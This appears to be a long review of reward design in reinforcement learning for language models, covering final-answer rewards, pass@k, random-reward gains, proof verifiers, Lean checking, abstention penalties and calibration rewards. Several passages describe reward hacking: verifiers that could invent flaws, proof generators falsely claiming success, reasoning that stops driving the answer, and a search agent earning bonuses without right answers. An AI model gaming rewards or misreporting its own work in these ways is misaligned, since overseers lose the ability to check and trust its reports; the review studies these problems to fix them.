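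DeepSeek's own later work criticises the final-answer reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe that models trained with this reward went from poor to near-perfect scores on competitions such as the AIME within a year, but still often wrote invalid or inconsistent proofs. When used to check proofs, the models often marked them as valid despite obvious logical flaws. The reward also cannot be applied to the many mathematical tasks that ask for a proof and have no final number to compare.

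*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures of whether the written reasoning is related to the answer.

*Causal importance* is the degree to which the model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token in turn, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference, measured as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the first token and that probability never changes, the score is 0.

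*Sufficiency* measures whether the reasoning alone points an outside reader to an answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out twice, once with the original question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because the reader can fill in missing steps.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry and matrix manipulation, using a rule-based score of the answer as the reward. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to write. On the matrix task, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate matrices.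 Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

This is probably because many of these puzzles don't require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained the model again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this did about as well as training with reasoning, and slightly better on average. Where either measure had ended high, training with reasoning led by 18 points. An accuracy reward doesn't favor informative reasoning when the model can get the answer without it. Uninformative reasoning doesn't lower accuracy in those cases, but it makes the model's work harder to check by reading.

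### New ability or better odds

Accuracy can rise because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it has become more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two by giving the model many attempts at each problem. *Success in k tries*, usually written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

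Single-try accuracy and success within 256 tries can move in opposite directions. If a model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, its single-try accuracy is 3.5%, but in 256 tries it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 80% and lowers the second to zero, single-try accuracy rises to 40%, while success within 256 tries falls to 50%.

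Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern when they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
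| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the whole run, single-try accuracy on the test problems nearly tripled, but the model lost the ability to solve about 43 of the 821 problems within 256 tries. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The later steps mainly raised accuracy on the training problems. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and the models trained with three of them solved very slightly more test problems within 256 tries than the untrained model did. At least for short training, their data are therefore stronger evidence that training doesn't expand the set of problems a model can solve than that it shrinks that set.

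They drew the same conclusion from individual problems. On the AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. By contrast, a model trained on the written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its untrained counterpart at every number of tries. This method is known as distillation, and its success shows that the starting model is not a fixed limit on what training can achieve.

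The way GRPO learns explains much of this. When every attempt at a problem fails, the advantages are all zero, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can also lose solutions the model already had. An update makes the correct solutions that appear in the group more likely, and because probabilities must add up to one, correct solutions that did not appear can become less likely.

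Plyusov and colleagues derive the chance that an update changes the policy while missing a particular rare solution. If a proportion μ of all attempts is correct, a proportion τ uses the rare solution, and the group has N attempts, the chance is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

With μ at 50% and τ at 1%, this comes to 49% for a group of two, 92% for a group of eight, 72% for 32 and 8% for 256. Very small groups often produce no update because both attempts pass or both fail, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Groups of eight, which are common because larger groups need more computation, do worst in this example. The proposed remedy multiplies the advantages by a power of the group's failure rate, so that problems the model already solves easily have less influence. With groups of eight, it raised average success in 256 tries on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% without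 reducing single-try accuracy or adding computation.

One objection to the comparison is that a large k rewards guessing. A program that picked AIME answers at random from the 1,000 possibilities would solve 23% of the problems in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a grade-school set. On the AIME, it had one for five of the six clear cases, though such reading can be too generous, as the solution with the cancelling errors shows.

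*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if a verifier marks both the answer and the reasoning as correct. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. Luck may therefore explain some of the problems the base model appears to solve when only its answers are checked, although the result depends on how accurately the verifier grades reasoning.

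Cai and colleagues tested whether a few worked solutions from a stronger model could extend what a model can solve. They found the problems that a model solved only after many tries or not at all in 256, and trained it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them. They then applied ordinary GRPO, and ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, standard RLVR lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 points, whereas the version with worked solutions raised it by 9.8. Together with the distillation result, this suggests that the obstacle is a lack of successful attempts to learn from. All these experiments used fairly small open models, and other researchers report that longer and more carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve.

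### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) raised doubts about whether an accuracy gain requires a meaningful reward. The paper describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with true ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers. The effect was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the AIME 2025, whose problems were newer.

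Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something already in the model. GRPO's clipping is one way this can happen. Random pushes up and down cancel on average while a token's probability stays within the clipping range. Above the range, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below the range it removes the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. With a range of 20% either way, the ceiling is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only occur below the floor, where it favors upward pushes. A token that starts at 0.5 has a reachable ceiling of 0.6, so the pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about.

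Researchers disagree about what that was. The original explanation was a habit of reasoning in computer code, which works well for Qwen models. Wu and colleagues instead proposed contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

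Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, given for wrong answers, quickly ruined it. They concluded that contamination was the main cause. Their evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 is strong, but the arithmetic experiment does not isolate the effect of contamination, because long calculations require different skills from competition problems and the reward gave partial credit for near misses.

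They also noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much worse when the question comes in a chat format absent from its early training. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model back to the accuracy it had without that format. Using the lower score as the baseline therefore overstates the reward's effect, because part of the measured gain is adaptation to the prompt.

Later results don't fit any single explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that false rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle, although that model almost never reasons in code. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a random-reward study whose training problems the researchers believed to be new to Qwen, but that doesn't rule out the model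 having memorised the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used strings of random tokens as training questions, and results differed sharply depending on whether they came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that the instruction can draw out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates then reinforce it.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Even so, an accuracy gain on an old benchmark with one family of models is weak evidence that the models learned anything from the reward. A stronger test would use problems newer than the model, include several model families, measure the starting score with the best available prompt, and compare the results with a run trained on random rewards.

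### Rewarding the proof

Shao and colleagues responded to the limits of final-answer rewards by training a model to judge whole proofs. They collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests, generated candidate proofs and had mathematicians grade a sample. Proofs scored 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had small errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's flaws and grades the proof. If the verifier's output followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.

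Under this reward, if the experts had graded a proof 0, the verifier could invent a flaw, grade the proof 0 and receive the full reward. The reward had the same weakness as final-answer accuracy because it depended only on the grade, not on the reasoning behind it.

The researchers closed the loophole with a second verifier, which they trained on expert ratings of the first one's analyses. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. They multiplied its score into the first verifier's reward, so an invented flaw lowered the reward even when the grade was right. The second verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. But that score was also part of the reward, and Pombal and colleagues found in translation that such scores can overstate a system's quality, so the true improvement may be smaller.

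The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the verifier's grade as the reward. When this proof generator assessed its own work, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it follow each proof with a self-assessment, and set the reward at

0.76 × (verifier's grade for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment).

The self-assessment scores well if its grade is close to the verifier's and the flaws it lists are real. The table shows the reward for some typical cases, assuming the listed flaws are judged to be real.

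| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Final-answer accuracy would give both failures in the last two rows a reward of 0. The table's rewards are higher for admitting a failure than for denying it, which is a step towards calibration, and highest for finding and fixing flaws before finishing.

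The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, which makes these results much better evidence than the comparisons graded by the model's own verifier.

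The proof verifiers are neural networks, which DeepSeek had avoided using to judge reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1*. Shao and colleagues tried to keep the verifier ahead of the generator by retraining it on the generator's latest proofs. At first, people labelled the difficult proofs. In the last two rounds, all the labels came from a majority vote over many verifier analyses, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with experts. A flaw that the verifiers consistently miss could still survive every round, because each round's labels come from the same models.

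Yu and colleagues tried a less demanding fix, adding the score for either causal importance or sufficiency to the accuracy reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the outside reader no longer needs the question itself. But sufficiency still rose when the researchers removed restatements of the question before scoring, so copying does not account for all of the improvement. Showing the model a few dozen worked solutions from a stronger model before the reinforcement learning also raised both measures. Neither measure tests whether the steps are true, so reasoning that leads both the model and the reader to the same wrong answer can score well on both.

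### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. As a verifier, it is as reliable as an answer key, but it checks the whole argument. It would have rejected the solution about the 900 residents at the line that adds the four counts up to 1,924.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to supply part of the reward for logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and rules in English and asks whether a statement is true, false or undetermined. A translation step turns the facts and the statement into Lean. The model then argues for each of the three verdicts and writes formal proofs for "true" and "false", which Lean checks. Standard GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole answer, but *VeriLogic* adds a further advantage only to the tokens of the argument that produced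 it. A proof can therefore gain or lose credit for its own validity, whether or not the response's verdict is right. Averaged over six benchmarks, the method beat the strongest alternative by 1.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model. Part of that gain may come from letting the model repair rejected proofs up to three times during the test.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the original problem. Small differences are easy to miss. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that subtracting 5 from some natural number below 5 gives 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A translation that makes the assumptions contradict each other is worse, because anything follows from a contradiction and the model could prove both the statement and its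 opposite. In training, such errors act like mistakes in an answer key and reward proofs of the wrong thing.

Other parts of the answer also go unchecked. In *VeriLogic*, the verdict "undetermined" has no formal proof, so its reward depends on the answer label and on consistency with the rest of the response. Lean doesn't check the English explanation beside a proof, and that explanation may be unclear or describe a different argument.

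## Accuracy scoring and the incentive to guess

Shao and colleagues gave their proof generator a small reward for admitting failure, but most rewards and benchmarks score such an admission 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring abstention as an error helps explain why language models still hallucinate (confidently state plausible falsehoods).

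### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has no idea of someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. More generally, if a grader gives only 1 or 0 and always gives 0 for abstaining, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model thinks its guess has any chance of being right. The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, so the argument depends on how many real tests are graded this way.

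"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may score less than a partly false answer.

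OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Response | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model chose to answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right.

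*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, repeated the comparison and added a second condition. With the questions unchanged, the newer model answered 16.0% correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. The newer model's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. The original ranking therefore reflected o4-mini's greater readiness to guess, not greater knowledge.

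The same figures suggest that the newer model had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When it could abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it attempted another 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

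p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, but its formula and the later version give 3.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy, it would score an average of +0.6 by guessing. At t = 0.5, its expected score from answering is +0.2, so it should answer.

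The rule has several equivalent forms. A test can give t points for abstaining and nothing for an error, which may be easier to explain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For any given t, these versions differ only by a constant factor and a constant offset. GRPO's advantages don't depend on either, so every version would train a model in the same way.

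The penalty can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a model attempts one question eight times, with one right answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions.

| Response | Advantage with plain accuracy | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +1.44 |
| Abstained | −0.38 | +0.83 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.98 |

With plain accuracy, the update makes abstaining less likely, exactly as it does wrong answers. With the penalty, it makes abstaining more likely.

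Exams for people have long used penalties like these, and so have some tests of language models. Kalai and colleagues also propose that tests state the penalty in the question and that existing mainstream benchmarks adopt this format. They call such questions "open rubric". If a test doesn't state the penalty, a model that rarely guesses will do best under harsh scoring, and one that often guesses will do best under lenient scoring. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

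In a test of the incentives, four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple check against hallucination. With the check, a model answers each question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
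| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a team choosing by accuracy would reject it. But with a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped by itself, which means the models could adjust their caution to some extent, but they did not adjust enough for harsher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

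Kalai and colleagues also report that the mitigation helped when errors carried no penalty, but in that case they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This shows that a second attempt is useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can abstain under plain accuracy without lowering its expected score, which their own argument rules out.

### Rewarding honest confidence

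A penalty scheme records only whether the model answered. The alternative is to have the model state its confidence with every answer and reward confidence that matches how often the model is right. This match is called *calibration*. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built such a reward into reinforcement learning and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

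c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. A confident right answer earns nearly 1, a confident wrong answer loses nearly 1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best choice of q is p, since any other value makes the last term positive and lowers the reward. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence, but only 0.20 by claiming certainty. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.09 on average.

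A *proper scoring rule* makes honest confidence the best policy, but that alone doesn't protect accuracy. If the reward were only the Brier term, a model that honestly reported a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. It could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone have this loophole. The logarithmic score has a similar fault even when combined with correctness. With natural logarithms, an honest 60% answer averages 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate error. Combining correctness with the Brier score avoids this because the Brier penalty can never exceed 1.

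RLCR is equivalent to averaging a threshold penalty over many thresholds. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that averaging penalty schemes in this way gives a reward that a model cannot improve by misstating its confidence. In the version of the penalty that yields RLCR, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t, twice its average score is 2q − q² when the answer is right and −q² when it is wrong, which are the RLCR rewards. Overstating confidence lowers the expected score because the model then answers at thresholds where abstaining would have been better.

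Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They also tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A score of 0 means perfect calibration.

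| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. After training on mathematics, it matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Its calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

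RLCR also has the model reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so the improvement might have come from the extra reasoning. Damani and colleagues tested this by instructing the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty in the same way. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the uncertainty reasoning from the RLCR model, its error rose to 0.09, still far below RLVR's. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

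*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao et al., 2026) adapted the idea to models that answer questions about images. Its reward adds a bonus for saying "I am not sure" when most of the model's attempts at the question are wrong, and a penalty for saying it when the question is answerable. On yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in a picture, calibration error was 0.085, compared with 0.272 with ordinary GRPO.

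Small changes to a confidence reward can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on what is visible in a photograph, scores a right answer at its stated confidence, a wrong answer at 0 and an abstention at 0.25. The expected score for answering is the chance of being right multiplied by the stated confidence, so it is highest when the stated confidence is 100%. A model that maximised this score would abstain when its chance of being right was below 25% and state 100% confidence in every answer it gave.

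### Cause, or failure to correct

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucinations to *pretraining* rather than accuracy scoring, and OpenAI likewise writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but accuracy scoring gives developers little reason to do this.

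In experiments by Damani and colleagues, a model trained by RLVR with an accuracy reward got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. These three figures match when a model claims complete certainty about nearly every answer. The model was already badly overconfident before this training. Its accuracy was 39.7% and its calibration error 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 93% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Most of the overconfidence therefore predated the accuracy reward, which removed what little hedging remained.

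On HotpotQA, accuracy rose much more than confidence, so the calibration error fell despite the rise in confidence. On the other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46. The RLVR reward did not measure confidence, and the researchers asked this model to state it only at test time. The rise in confidence was a side effect of training on correctness, observed in one fairly small model.

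Other evidence points to some harm from later training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites AbstentionBench, a set of 20 datasets on which reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a finding that confident errors increased over the training stages of Tulu 3. It also cites an older result in which models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated until researchers adjusted the temperature, a single setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Training had distorted the scale of those models' confidence but left much of the information in it intact. Similarly, the separate confidence model in the RLCR experiments recovered useful information from the RLVR model's answers, although the RLVR model's own stated confidence could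 not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

It is harder to test the further claim that leaderboards perpetuate hallucinations by influencing which models developers release. The experiment with the consistency check shows what a team would choose if it cared only about accuracy, but not what real teams chose. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so the incentive did not prevent a developer from training a model to be cautious, though it may have made such training less attractive.

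Penalizing wrong answers also solves only part of the problem, because it rewards abstaining when the model's confidence is low but does not ensure that this confidence is accurate. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to its answer being right, but the true figure is 50%. With a penalty of 3 points, it will answer because its estimated score is +0.6, but it will average −1. Repeated penalties in training can correct this overconfidence on familiar kinds of questions, but the calibration errors on unfamiliar ones show that the correction carries over only partly.

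### One threshold or many

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with misstating how much weight a lift can carry. Fabricated legal citations also do more harm than a made-up acronym, and Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. A lawyer would want a much higher confidence threshold for answering than someone looking for ideas would. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any penalty greater than zero.

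Published scoring schemes set different confidence thresholds for answering. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% when a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. *I-CALM* (2026) tested a prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with any fixed penalty builds a single threshold into the model. Its method instead trains the model to follow whatever threshold the prompt gives.

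Evidence on whether existing models follow stated thresholds is mixed. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more often as the penalty rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites earlier work in which leading models also refused more often at higher penalties, but their choices still did not maximise their scores. The RiskEval study of 2026, however, found that abstention hardly changed with the penalty. It also found that scores improved when a simple rule determined whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. This favours asking the model for its confidence and letting the user or a program decide, as RLCR allows.

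Stated thresholds also don't settle what a model should do in ordinary use, since people rarely specify one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect, and note that real answers can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask for clarification instead of abstaining. Models can also become too cautious, as when a legal model trained for factual accuracy learned to avoid committing itself.

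### Scoring practice by late 2026

A few benchmarks now penalize errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining. When it appeared in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, according to Ravikumar. A version updated in November 2026 also reports hallucination rates. Voss gives the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The accuracy threshold matters because a model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero.

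Some developers have added similar measures. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" of right answers minus wrong ones. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but accuracy remains its main score. Kalai and colleagues also object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always stated zero confidence would have a perfect calibration error of 0, while one that was always right but stated zero confidence would have the worst possible score.

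Most headline scores do not reflect these changes. Ravikumar finds that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still give no credit for declining to answer. All four date from 2019 to 2021, so they are weak evidence about newer tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) provides stronger evidence from the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration results, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report had done so in 2023.

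Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say their review is illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. They propose that every benchmark publish a calibration score beside its main result. For multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, this would require little more than recording the model's confidence, since answers are already graded as right or wrong. Calibration is harder to measure for long free-form answers, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as correct or how to define confidence in a whole text.

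One of the newest reliability tests, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4% in December 2026. Such a test can expose occasional mistakes that are hidden in an average accuracy score, but consistency on easy questions is a separate skill from recognising which hard ones to leave unanswered.

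## Partial-credit scores in place of accuracy

A penalty for wrong answers doesn't help on tasks so hard that every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about the author's own training runs, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics with a reward of 0 or 1. In about 70% of training steps, every attempt scored 0.

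### Two kinds of partial credit

Designers add partial credit so that two wrong answers can get different scores. One kind measures how close an answer is to the correct one. When Verma trained a model to draw a box around an object in a picture, the reward was the area its box shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. The average reward rose from 0.321 to a peak of 0.881 at step 44. A model can hardly raise this score without locating the object better.

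Closeness is harder to measure in text. F1, a common score for short answers, measures word overlap, like the F-score version of ROUGE-1. If the reference is "12 May 1875" and the model writes "10 May 1875", two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67, even though the answer is wrong.

The other kind of partial credit gives points for behaviour that usually accompanies good answers, such as citing a source. A model can earn these points without getting any closer to the right answer, and making the bonus small offers limited protection. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them earn 0.1 for a citation. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so GRPO gives the four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as if those four had been right. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so a small bonus produces only a small advantage, but the citation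 is still the only thing the model can learn from in that group.

### A search agent with a five-part reward

Verma's main case is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, several times if necessary. With a reward for correct answers alone, it levelled off below a smaller published agent. Verma reasoned that this reward could not teach the agent when to search or how to use what it found, and replaced it with a sum of five parts:

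reward = F1 + grounding − search cost − repetition − invalid actions.

The grounding bonus compared the answer's words with the retrieved passages. The three penalties covered the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed search commands. Only F1 depended on the reference answer. The agent could earn the grounding bonus by copying a wrong name from a passage and avoid most of the penalties by searching less.

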